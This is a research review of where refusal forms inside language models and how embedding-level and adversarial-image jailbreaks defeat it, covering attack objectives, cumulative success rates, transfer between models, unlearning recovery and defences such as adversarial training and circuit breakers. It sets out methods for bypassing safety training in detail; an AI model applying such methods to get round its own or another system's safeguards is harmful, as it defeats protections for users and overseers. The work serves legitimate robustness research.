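In *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier at each layer to tell malicious from safe instructions. In Vicuna and Llama-2, its accuracy passed 95 percent at layer 10 or 11 and 98 percent in the last layers. Accuracy was much lower in Alpaca, a model without safety training. This suggests that safety training makes the two kinds of instruction easier to separate, and that the classifier was not just detecting differences in topic or style.

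Zhang and colleagues measured the gap only at the last token, so its near-zero value does not show that the lower layers cannot identify malicious content, as they conclude it does. If a prompt ends with the standard marker for the assistant's turn, the last position starts from the same vector whatever the user has asked. The gap there must therefore start at zero, and it can grow only as attention brings in information from the request. Early layers might already be building a representation of something dangerous at the word "bomb" while the last position shows no trace of it.

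The layer-wise gap seems to be a stable property of a model. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with ten sets of requests and found consistent safety layers. They then tried to find the exact boundaries using the second step of an established method, which scales candidate layers up or down and counts how many harmless requests the model wrongly refuses. They could not reproduce the method's published results, and three sets of requests did not lead to a unique group of layers. The evidence therefore supports a rough region in which the separation appears, but not a precise first and last safety layer.

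### Safety signals in other layers

When researchers disturb individual layers instead of comparing hidden states, the effects reach well beyond the middle. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, scaled the attention and feed-forward network of one layer at a time, first up and then down, and counted the safe responses to harmful requests, $C_{l,+}$ and $C_{l,-}$. A layer's sensitivity is the difference between the counts:

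$$S_l = |C_{l,+} - C_{l,-}|$$

They used 36,000 requests in 18 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, sensitivity peaked at layer 8 in many of the languages. Japanese and Korean had further peaks at layers 12 to 14, and Dutch at layers 18, 19 and 29. In all four models they tested, scaling the second or third most sensitive layer had nearly as large an effect as scaling the first. A peak shows that refusal depends on what the layer does, but it doesn't prove that the layer specialises in refusal, because scaling a layer can disrupt much else besides safety.

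Li, Song and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to examine what the layers of Llama-3.1-8B represent. Sparse autoencoders break a hidden state into features that people can often interpret. At layer 3, harmful requests activated features for single words and local phrases, such as lying or spying. At layer 7, the features concerned concrete dangerous activities, including bomb-making. Features for harmful intent and deception appeared at layer 11, and features for broader categories, such as illegal activity and hate, appeared at layer 15. So the early layers represent dangerous subject matter, although harmful and harmless requests separate clearly at the last position only in later layers.

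Newer architectures may spread refusal across more of the network. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) reports that changing two or three middle layers was enough to disable refusal in older models, but not in many recent ones. The difference was greatest in mixture-of-experts models, which contain hundreds of alternative feed-forward networks per layer and use only a few for each token. In work on defences, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) still found in *AnchorRep* that the middle layers were the best place to modify a model's representations of harmful requests, but their five models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and were mostly older designs.

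Safety behaviour is harder to locate in individual weights or neurons than in whole layers. Li, Su and colleagues used several methods to select the weights or neurons most important for safety, repeating each with ten sets of harmful requests. They divided the number of components common to all ten selections by the number that appeared in at least one, so 1 would mean perfect agreement. For most settings the result was between 0.28 and 0.72. It fell to 0.37 or less after they excluded components that also mattered for harmless requests. That is still far more agreement than chance would produce, since ten random selections of 1 percent of the weights would have almost none in common. The results suggest that some components matter for safety whichever harmful requests are used, while many others vary with the requests, and that the components for understanding a request overlap closely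 with those for refusing it.

### Why the first tokens of the answer matter so much

In many models, the first few tokens of the answer largely determine whether the model refuses. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96 percent of the answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even the base version of the model, which has no safety training, tends to continue a refusal once it has begun one. When the researchers made its answers start with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 69 percent to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the phrase.

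Safety training can therefore succeed by changing little beyond the opening words. Qi and colleagues measured how much it had changed the model at each token $t$ of a harmful answer $y$ to a request $x$:

$$D_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero when they assign the same probabilities to the next token, was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3-8B. When given the opening of a harmful response, the safety-trained models often continued it, and the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50 percent as the opening grew longer.

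*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that small models forced to begin an answer with an expression of agreement went on to comply with harmful requests, even though they still represented the requests as harmful. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the forced agreement reduced refusals from 100 to 3 percent. It could not have changed the prompt's hidden states, because tokens cannot attend to later ones, and a classifier could detect harmful requests from those states almost perfectly. Adding a harmfulness vector back during the first half of a short response restored refusal in 42 percent of cases, as many as adding it throughout, while adding it only during the second half restored refusal in 6 percent.

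Recognition can improve as a harmful answer goes on. Chua and colleagues found that models recognised harm in their own output after failing to recognise it in the prompt, but usually too late to change the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the clearest signal of harm is at the marker for the assistant's turn. It also reports that the later this marker is inserted again in an answer, the easier it is to tell harmful answers from harmless ones.

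This matters for continuous channels because a model's own words are ordinary text. Even if an image skips some layers, the model's description of a bomb in the image passes through every layer as the model writes it. Skipped computation is therefore most likely to matter at the very start of the answer, which is also where safety depends most in models with this kind of training. Better training can reduce that dependence. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training at positions 20 to 100 of the response. A model trained this way would have more chances to stop later if it missed the harm in a picture.

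### Whether the check can come too early

If refusal forms in the middle layers, a model might fail to refuse a request whose harmful meaning emerges only later. In *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) studied prompts in which the context gives an innocuous word a harmful meaning. They decoded the word's hidden state after each layer of Llama-3-8B and averaged the results over 29 requests that the model failed to refuse. The word had its ordinary meaning in the early layers, and the harmful meaning became dominant only later. The ordinary meaning was still dominant at layer 12, where Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction.

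Yona and colleagues suggest that the model checks for harm before the harmful meaning has formed. This fits the role of attention in refusal, since an attention head in layer 10 can use only what the word's hidden state contains by then. But refusal had failed for all 29 requests. If the meaning shifts just as late in requests that the model refuses, timing cannot be the cause of the failures. The model may also keep checking for harm after layer 12, which is the layer where the direction works best for controlling refusal.

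The researchers also suggest that the hidden state may mix both meanings, with enough of the harmful one to shape the answer but too little to trigger a refusal. In Gemma 3 27B, more context supporting the harmful meaning led to more refusals, which fits this explanation. It would also fit the timing explanation if the added context made the meaning shift earlier in the network. The study shows that the meaning can shift late in the network, but it does not establish that the late shift prevents refusal.

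For images that enter at the input, the timing should be more favourable. Many visual tokens already resemble middle-layer text states when they arrive, so a harmful meaning would often be present well before layer 12. The delay is in the transfer to the text positions, which in LLaVA-1.5 begin to use image content at about layer 9. LLaVA-1.5 is built on Vicuna, which derives from Llama 2, and in Llama-2 7B the refusal direction is at layer 14. The image content therefore has only about five layers in which to influence refusal, but these are also the layers where harmful and harmless text requests become separable.

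### Entry at layer 0, 8 or 20

Suppose that a vector $v$ enters a 32-layer model at layer $e$, again counting from 0, so that $e = 0$ is the ordinary input. The last position of the prompt can attend to $v$ only from layer $e$ onwards. Its hidden state at the start of any layer up to and including $e$ therefore cannot depend on $v$ at all:

$$\frac{\partial x_{\text{last}}^{(l)}}{\partial v} = 0 \quad \text{for } l \le e$$

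For a model like Llama-3 8B, with its refusal direction at layer 12, the consequences are as follows.

| Entry layer | Layers that never process the vector | Layers in which the last position can attend to it | Of these, layers before layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| 20 | 20 | 12 | 0 |

A vector that enters at layer 0 passes through every layer, so if the model fails to refuse, the reason must lie in what the vector contains, how the layers respond to it or what the model learned in training.

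An input that enters at layer 8 probably skips little of the computation that feeds the refusal direction. It still passes through layers 8 to 11 before reaching layer 12, the layer that stood out across languages in Llama-3.1-8B. In LLaVA-1.5, the text positions would barely have begun to use the image by layer 8 anyway.

The inserted positions would miss the early layers' processing. Those layers might combine separate patches, such as a pipe, a fuse and a timer, into a single dangerous object. They might also activate features like those for dangerous activities at layer 7, which later safety computation could depend on. Training an adapter on captions encourages it to supply the concept of a bomb, because captions name objects, but does not particularly encourage it to supply whatever else the early layers attach to the word. The features for harmful intent at layer 11 are less of a concern,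 because the typed words often express the intent.

Entry at layer 20 could remove much more. The last position's state at layer 12 would be identical for a picture of a bomb and a picture of a cake, so any refusal based on the picture would have to form in the last 12 layers. That may be possible. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 affected safety in Dutch, and Chua and colleagues made the model several times more resistant to jailbreaks with a training objective applied at layers 25 to 28. But their training also included explicit refusals, so the gain doesn't show what late layers can do on their own. The effect of entry at layer 20 will also differ between models. In Yi 6B, which also has 32 layers, the refusal direction is at layer 20, so the input would enter at the layer where that direction is most effective.

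The direct test would be to insert the same harmful content at different layers and count the refusals. The late-entry experiments of Choraria and colleagues and of Fan, Tong and colleagues varied the entry layer with the images held fixed, but they measured accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, not refusal. Adding a refusal count to such an experiment would not be enough, because late entry without retraining impairs comprehension, and a model may fail to refuse only because it cannot tell what a picture shows. Retraining restores comprehension but may itself weaken refusal, since, as Qi and colleagues note, even fine-tuning on harmless data can do so. A convincing test would retrain a separate copy of the model for each entry layer, including layer 0, on the same data, and compare refusals only for pictures that all the copies can describe.

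## Attacks that optimise input embeddings directly

An attacker who can freely set a few soft tokens at the ordinary input can make open chat models answer most requests that they would refuse in plain text. These tokens still pass through every layer, including those where the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests separate, so the attacks succeed for some reason other than bypassing the early layers.

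### What the attacker optimises

The attacker leaves the model's weights unchanged and supplies the harmful request in ordinary words. After the request come one or more soft tokens, $P$, whose numbers the attacker can change. The attacker also writes an opening that agrees to the request, and searches for the $P$ that makes this opening as probable as possible:

$$\min_{P}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi\big(y_i \mid E(x_i), P\big)$$

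$E(x_i)$ stands for the word embeddings of request $i$, $y_i$ is the compliant opening for that request, and $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to that opening. Setting $N = 1$ gives an individual attack, made for one request, while a larger $N$ gives a universal attack, a single set of soft tokens meant to work on many requests, including new ones.

The objective covers only the opening of the answer, because the first few tokens largely determine whether a model refuses. The model then generates the harmful content itself, so the attacker doesn't need to know any of it.

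### Searching over vectors and over words

Gradient descent can adjust soft tokens in small steps, but a search over words has to jump from one word's embedding to another's. The gradient is reliable only close to the current embedding, and other words lie well outside that range. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the standard attack that searches over words, therefore uses the gradient only to suggest replacements and runs the model to find out which ones help. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) reports that an individual attack needed nine steps on average to produce the compliant opening, and that this was four orders of magnitude faster than comparable searches over words.

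Soft tokens can also reach points that no word occupies. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Steerable by Design*, although they studied concept steering rather than refusal. They steered models to bring a chosen concept into every reply, then optimised soft tokens to remove it. One attack left the soft tokens unrestricted, while the other required each to be a weighted average of real word embeddings, which still allows small steps. When the steering came from an instruction in the prompt, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct kept 45 percent of its concept score under the unrestricted attack and 51 percent under the restricted one, and SmolLM3-3B kept 34 and 50 percent. Most of the effect evidently didn't require vectors outside the region that words span, although the restricted attack had four times as many optimisation steps.

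Searching over embeddings does not always produce a stronger attack in practice than searching over text, even though it is less constrained. A plain-text suffix written by another language model left the same Qwen model with only 26 percent of its concept score. However, the search for that suffix could use the test instructions, while the soft tokens were tested on instructions that had not been used to optimise them. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) reports that soft prompts generally came closer than prompts made of real tokens to a chosen set of next-word probabilities, but that some distributions remained hard to produce.

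### How to read a success rate of 100 percent

Schwinn and colleagues attacked four open 7-billion-parameter models: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Llama Guard, a content-screening model. They used 520 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. Individual attacks succeeded on every request for every model, except for one configuration on Vicuna that reached 99.4 percent. Universal attacks optimised on half of the requests succeeded on nearly all of the other half.

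These rates are cumulative because the researchers collected answers at many points during the search and counted an attack as successful if any answer passed. When they judged only the answer from the first point at which the target opening appeared, the success rate for individual attacks on Llama 2 fell from 100 to 68.5 percent.

Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $m$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^m$, which is 99 percent for 20 attempts at $p = 0.2$. Successive points in one search resemble each other, so the attempts are not independent and the real gain is smaller. Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that mistakes 5 percent of refusals for successful attacks would mark 64 percent of requests as broken after 20 independent answers each,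 even if the model had refused every time.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that matching phrases can misjudge answers, so they also used a toxicity classifier, whose scores rose significantly in three of the four models. They didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the figures measure the models' willingness to answer more than the practical danger of the answers.

The cumulative rate is the relevant one for someone who runs the model privately, because they can read all the answers and keep the best. For a service that limits or logs requests, the rate for a single attempt is more informative.

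The researchers also compared the attack with fine-tuning. They optimised a universal attack on 130 of the requests, separately fine-tuned Llama 2 to remove its refusals, and tested both on the remaining 390 requests. Fine-tuning reached 88.8 percent after 50 steps. The soft tokens matched that after 30 steps and reached 93.6 percent after 90, while using less memory. Longer or better-tuned fine-tuning might have closed the gap, so the result doesn't establish that fine-tuning is weaker. It does show that a few added vectors can undo about as much safety training as changing the weights.

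### Facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten

The same method can test unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Schwinn and colleagues wrote 55 questions about Harry Potter for a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the books. The original model answered 34.5 percent correctly and the unlearned one 3.6 percent. Under the best attack, the unlearned model produced the right answer at least once for 30.9 percent of the questions. The target opening never contained the answer, so the facts must have come from the model's weights.

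Here too, much of the gain comes from repeated attempts. Sampling 100 answers per question without optimised vectors reached 27.8 percent, while the best attack reached only 25.5 percent without the guesses it also read from intermediate layers. The evidence that the attack works is stronger on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors that a model first learns and then unlearns. There, overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.26 or 0.28 without the attack to at least 0.49 with it.

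In both cases, training had suppressed a behaviour without removing the ability behind it. Refusal training works the same way, since a model that refuses a request can still contain the information needed to answer it.

### The request still passes through every layer

In these attacks, the harmful request consists of ordinary tokens, which every layer processes, and the soft tokens come after it. Because no position can attend to later ones, the attack leaves the hidden states at the request's tokens unchanged at every layer. Later positions can still use anything the early layers compute about a dangerous word. The attack can change only what happens afterwards, at the soft tokens and at the template markers where the answer begins.

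The arithmetic of attention shows one way in which an added vector could override refusal. Take a single attention head at the last position, and let $o$ be its output without the attack. If one soft token is added and receives a share $\alpha$ of the attention, the output becomes

$$o' = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\, v_P$$

where $v_P$ is the value that the head computes from the soft token. The contribution of the request shrinks to $1-\alpha$ of its former size, and a new term of the attacker's choosing joins it. The balance of attention among the words of the request does not change. Petrov et al. (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derive this as a general limit on soft prompts: they can only bias an attention layer's output in a fixed direction, so they can bring out or combine skills a model already has, but cannot teach it tasks that need new patterns of attention.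 The limit holds exactly for given inputs to a layer. Later layers receive altered inputs, so their attention can shift in more complicated ways.

This fits what Arditi and colleagues saw with a text suffix in Qwen 1.8B, where the heads that feed the refusal direction attended to the suffix instead of the request. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, treats suppression of the refusal direction as a signature of successful attacks in general. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) tested suppression more deliberately, by optimising text suffixes to suppress a second refusal-related direction, independent of the usual one. The suffixes clearly weakened that direction and jailbroke the model 36 percent of the time, again with the harmful request still in the prompt. These measurements come from text suffixes, so applying them to soft tokens is an inference.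 But soft tokens give the attacker more control over the same attention heads, so there is little reason to expect a different mechanism.

High success rates for optimised soft tokens are thus evidence of how freely the attacker can search the embedding space, and almost no evidence about the effect of skipping early processing. The case is less clear when the soft tokens come before the request, because the words of the request can then attend to them and the words' hidden states may change, although every layer still processes every word.

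### Where optimised vectors lie

The available measurements suggest that soft tokens don't have to resemble middle-layer states for an attack to succeed, and that successful vectors can lie in quite different parts of the embedding space. Skipped computation could still contribute to an attack if its soft tokens did resemble those states, as many visual tokens do.

An attacker can shift the embeddings of the request itself instead of adding soft tokens, and some of the resulting vectors are almost indistinguishable from word embeddings. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) replaced every shifted vector with its nearest vocabulary entry and recovered exactly the original text on all four models they tested. In a paper on a defence, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) found that the norm ratio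 and cosine similarity between successful attack vectors and the embeddings they started from were both very close to 1.

Such small changes can have large effects because the vectors have so many entries. Suppose each entry of an embedding has a size of about $s$, and the attacker changes each one by $0.1s$. If the signs of the changes are unrelated to the embedding, the cosine between the old and new vectors is $1/\sqrt{1.01}$, or 0.995. Now suppose a layer adds up the $d$ entries with weights of 1 and −1. For an ordinary embedding, most terms cancel and the total is around $s\sqrt{d}$. But the attacker can choose the signs of the changes to match the weights, so that the changes add up to $0.1sd$. In Gemma 2 9B, where $d$ is 3,584, this is six times the ordinary total. Real layers are more complicated, but gradient descent exploits the same effect.

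Soft tokens optimised without constraints tend to end up far from word embeddings. Bailey et al. (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that learned soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those of natural language. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a researcher's post, reports measurements of harmless soft prompts in Gemma 3 4B. One trained to make answers concise had a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with its nearest words, which included "London" and a Korean verb form. Its hidden states in the middle of the network were also unlike those of text. At layer 17, a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text reconstructed them with about 50 times the baseline error for random tokens. A soft prompt for answering in Spanish was much closer to normal text. Training the soft prompts inside a sentence, such as an instruction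 to "be" something, also brought the error for the conciseness prompt back towards the baseline.

A learned vector can therefore be near words, or far from both words and the middle-layer states of text, depending on its training. No one seems to have directly compared attack vectors at the input with middle-layer states, as Krojer and colleagues did for images. But the attack vectors that stay next to their original words show that an attack can succeed without imitating those states.

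The words nearest to a vector also reveal little about what it does. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) hypothesised that close to any text, however irrelevant, there is a continuous prompt that performs a given task almost as well as the best one. The unchanged text that Li, Fung and colleagues recovered is an example, since it looks like a request the model would refuse.

### Training against perturbed vectors

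Developers can use the attacker's search as part of training. In continuous adversarial training, they look for a small change $\delta$ to the embeddings of a harmful request that favours a harmful answer $y$ over a refusal $z$, then adjust the weights $\theta$ to restore the refusal. In simplified form:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\delta}\;\Big[\log \pi_\theta\big(y \mid E(x)+\delta\big) - \log \pi_\theta\big(z \mid E(x)+\delta\big)\Big]$$

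Adversarial training on embeddings takes much less compute than generating adversarial text for every training example. It also protects against text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why. In a simplified attention model, training against larger changes to the embeddings lowers an upper bound on the error under attacks made in the input space.

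In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) improved the method by giving more weight to the examples the model handles worst. Without any such training, Zephyr-7B fulfilled an average of 86 percent of harmful requests across four kinds of text attack. Standard continuous training reduced this to 7.5 percent in their reproduction, and their version reduced it to 3.9 percent. For a variant that also trains on adversarial text, their weighting lowered the rate from 1.25 percent to zero. The test used only 40 requests, so when the measured rate for any one attack is zero, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. Llama 3 8B also reached zero in one setting, but its score on harmless questions fell to 65 percent.

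All four attacks used text, and resistance to text attacks is weak evidence of resistance to soft tokens. Easley and Farquhar measured both kinds of resistance on Gemma 2 9B. Their defence, LIRA, trains the model to represent a disguised harmful request the same way as the plain version it refuses. A stronger form, AdLIRA, repeatedly trains the first third of the layers to get around the defence and then the middle third to block the workaround.

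| Training of Gemma 2 9B | Success of embedding attack | Success of token attack |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 95.3% | 57.1% |
| Gradient difference (penalises unwanted answers) | 93.9% | 44.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 19.0% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% |

Circuit breakers, which push the hidden states for harmful content away from their original directions, cut the success of the token attack by more than half but barely affected the embedding attack. AdLIRA stopped about half of the embedding attacks, but only under a restriction Easley and Farquhar added, which discarded very small adjustments. They report that without this restriction, embedding attacks succeeded almost every time against every defence.

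The results for circuit breakers are a reason to distrust low reported attack success rates. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) included an embedding attack in its original tests and reported a success rate of 9.6 percent on Llama 3 8B. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised this to 51.7 percent by using a better search and a different starting point. The rate reached 100 percent when they judged 20 answers per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. They checked 20 of the harmful verdicts by hand and found one mistake, on a request for which other answers were harmful. The fair comparison with the original 9.6 percent is 51.7, since the 100 percent result came from changing the way of counting as well as the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a similar pattern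 for text-level defences. Attacks adapted to each of 12 published defences succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

Other defences perturb the hidden states in later layers instead of the input embeddings, which *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes as an extension of the same idea. One method, from *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025), removes refusal features from the hidden states during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that training on perturbed hidden states concentrated refusal in fewer directions, with two components accounting for about 75 percent of the variation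 between harmful and harmless requests. The trained model withstood the removal of refusal directions taken from a range of models better than models with other safety training did. But it was more vulnerable than they were when the attacker computed the direction from the model itself, which anyone with the weights can do.

Castillo and colleagues changed the architecture instead. Their model, Mancelle-3B, learns from the start of pretraining to take steering signals through a separate encoder that the text cannot alter. It kept 81 percent of its concept score under the free soft-token attack. However, the model also adds a learned vector for each token at 14 of its layers, and when the attacker could set those vectors too, it kept only 28 percent. The model immediately rescales input embeddings, so only their direction matters, but the vectors added later can be any size. More than a third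 of the entries in those added vectors, once optimised, lay outside the range of all real tokens. Resistance at the input therefore doesn't guarantee resistance at later entry points. This is relevant to models that inject visual features at several layers, although an attacker would normally have to reach those layers through pixels and an encoder.

### Who can run the attack

Anyone who can run this attack on a private copy of a model could also fine-tune it, and Easley and Farquhar say their defence does not stop an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Schwinn and Geisler call embedding attacks an unrealistically strong threat for proprietary models and consider them mainly relevant to open ones.

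Services that accept prompt embeddings are the exception, at least when they run an unmodified open-weight model. A caller can optimise soft tokens on a private copy, then send them to the service and run the attack on its hardware. The attack could also reach tools or private data that are available to the hosted model but not to the private copy.

If a service keeps its model's weights secret, the caller would have to optimise the soft tokens on another model and hope that they carry over. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested this by optimising soft prompts on one open model and applying them to others with vectors of the same length. It concludes that attacks in representation space fail to transfer where attacks on the data itself succeed. The reason is that soft tokens depend on a model's coordinate system, and there is no reason to expect separately trained models to share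 one, even if they behave alike. Leaving aside details of the rescaling, if every vector in a copy of a model were rotated by the same amount and the weights adjusted to match, the copy would give identical answers to every text. Any adversarial text would therefore work on both, but a soft token optimised for the original would point in an arbitrary direction in the copy. A service that has lightly fine-tuned an open model is probably more exposed, because its vectors will still mostly line up with those of the public version.

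## Adversarial images and the limits an image encoder imposes

An attacker who can only upload a picture cannot set soft tokens directly, because the encoder and adapter determine which vectors reach the language model. This gives little protection against someone who has the model's weights, since optimised images defeat refusal in open vision models nearly as reliably as optimised soft tokens do. But an image optimised on one model usually fails on others, which matters more in practice because users of commercial services don't have the weights.

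### From soft tokens back to pixels

Let $x$ be the image, $f$ the encoder and $g$ the adapter, so that the soft tokens are $p = g(f(x))$. As before, the attacker wants to reduce a loss $L$ that falls as a compliant answer becomes more likely. The chain rule converts the gradient for the soft tokens into a gradient for the pixels:

$$\nabla_x L = J_f^{\top} J_g^{\top}\, \nabla_p L$$

$J_f$ and $J_g$ are the matrices of partial derivatives of the encoder and the adapter. The multiplication removes any change to the soft tokens that would help the attack but that no small change to the pixels can produce.

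In the original LLaVA, the adapter is a single matrix that maps the 1,024 numbers CLIP produces for each image patch to the 5,120 that a 13-billion-parameter language model takes in for each token. A visual token can therefore vary in at most 1,024 independent directions, a fifth of those available to someone who sets soft tokens freely. CLIP restricts visual tokens further, because no image produces some combinations of those 1,024 numbers.

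The attacker still has a great deal of freedom. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) calculated that there are about $10^{362507}$ possible pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Such a picture occupies 32 positions in MiniGPT-4, an early open vision model, while 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow only $10^{128}$ combinations.

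Researchers often limit how far each colour value may move from its value in an ordinary photograph. A change of 8/255, for example, is about 3 percent of the full range and hard to see. The limit matters if the attacker needs to get the picture past a person, such as an honest user who will pass it to an assistant, but someone attacking a model in their own chat can ignore it and upload pure noise.

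### The experiments of 2023

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) first tried to make the chat model Vicuna produce chosen toxic phrases by optimising text. The better of two existing methods succeeded in at most 8 percent of cases, even with 30 adjustable tokens. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the search was weak, they built test problems on the older model GPT-2 that brute force had already solved. The better method solved only 11 percent of them, so its low success rate on Vicuna was poor evidence of robustness.

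They then optimised images against MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter, and every attack succeeded within 500 steps. The text was ordinary conversation that contained no harmful request, and an answer counted as toxic if the target words appeared anywhere in it. The result therefore shows control over the output more than a failure to refuse. In a few further examples, the text contained a harmful request. One model refused to explain how to get away with murder, then began to answer when the researchers added an optimised image, although its advice was poor.

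Qi, Henderson and colleagues tested refusal on a larger scale. They optimised one image to make MiniGPT-4 produce 66 derogatory sentences, then paired it with 40 harmful text requests. They sampled ten answers to each request and judged them by hand. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers when there was no limit on the pixel changes.

| Type of request | Ordinary image | Optimised image | Optimised text |
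|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| Violence and crime | 50.1 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| Hostility towards humanity | 20.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |

The image increased compliance even with requests far from the subject of the 66 sentences, which included no instructions for crimes. Qi, Henderson and colleagues liken it to a learned prompt that switches the model into a different mode. But MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of the requests in two categories without the image, so its refusals were unreliable. The comparison with text also overstates the image's advantage. The text search used about 12 times as much computation, but its method was older than GCG and made the model less likely to comply with violent requests.

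In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) compared image and text attacks more fairly. They attacked a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, which had stronger safety training, and used GCG for the text attack. The harmful requests again came in the text, and they judged the answers to 100 new requests by hand. With an ordinary photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the model complied with 4 percent of requests. Optimised changes to the image of up to 2/255 raised this only to 8 percent, but changes of up to 4/255 raised it to 76 percent and changes of up to 8/255 to 92 percent. With no limit on the changes, compliance was 64 percent, apparently because the search had fitted the target openings too closely and the model then failed to answer the question. GCG reached 82 percent, so most of images' earlier advantage over text came from the weakness of the earlier text searches.

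Bailey and colleagues also tried to give an image the same embedding as a written prompt. The modality gap prevented them from getting close enough to affect the model, as another group had already found. They then optimised the image so that the model's next-word probabilities matched those it produced with the prompt, which stated that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. With the best image, 85 percent of answers to related questions were consistent with the move, and one named the Tiber as the river beside the tower. An image can therefore have much the same effect as a text even when their embeddings are not close.

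Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in pieces*, put the harmful content in the image and left only a vague question in the text, such as how to make the things shown. Their attack used CLIP, whose weights are public, and needed no access to the language model. They altered an innocent-looking picture until CLIP's output for it nearly matched the output for a harmful target:

$$\min_{x}\; \big\| f(x) - h_{\text{target}} \big\|_2$$

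They tried four kinds of target across eight categories of prohibited content, and three annotators judged the answers.

| Target for the optimised image | Success on LLaVA | Success on LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of a harmful text | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Picture of harmful words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| Picture of a harmful object | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture of both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

The search finds a disguised image that gives the language model nearly the same vectors as the undisguised target picture would. It does not try to suppress refusal, so the high success rates mostly reflect how these models treat harmful pictures in general. The disguise only helps to get the picture past a person or a filter. The text targets failed because of the modality gap. Shayegani and colleagues suspect that an image pushed towards the text region ends up unlike any real image the model has seen.

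### Why optimised images rarely work on other models

Early studies suggested that these attacks depend on the particular model. Bailey and colleagues optimised an image to make LLaVA repeat a fixed sentence, but the image never worked on BLIP-2. An image optimised on two models at once worked 99.8 and 80.6 percent of the time on those models, but it also never worked on BLIP-2. Qi, Henderson and colleagues found some transfer when they measured how often models gave toxic continuations of provocative text. An image made for another model raised LLaVA's rate from 9.2 percent to at most 20.6 percent, while an image made for LLaVA itself raised it to 52.3 percent.

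*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 open models, with the harmful requests given as text. Every optimised image jailbroke the model it was made for, usually after fewer than 500 optimisation steps, whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training. Almost none worked on another model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. An image optimised against eight models together took about as many steps as an image optimised against one, and it worked on all eight but on no others.

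In experiments, an adversarial image made for one model worked partially on another only when the two were near-copies. When two models started from identical parts and one received some extra training data, an image made for the first raised the second's harmfulness score from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 87.5 percent on the original. More training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image made for a model after one pass through its data had little effect on the same model after three passes. Images optimised against eight close relatives of a model worked almost fully on that model, unless its developers had trained the adapter alone before training it together with the language model, in which case the images failed completely.

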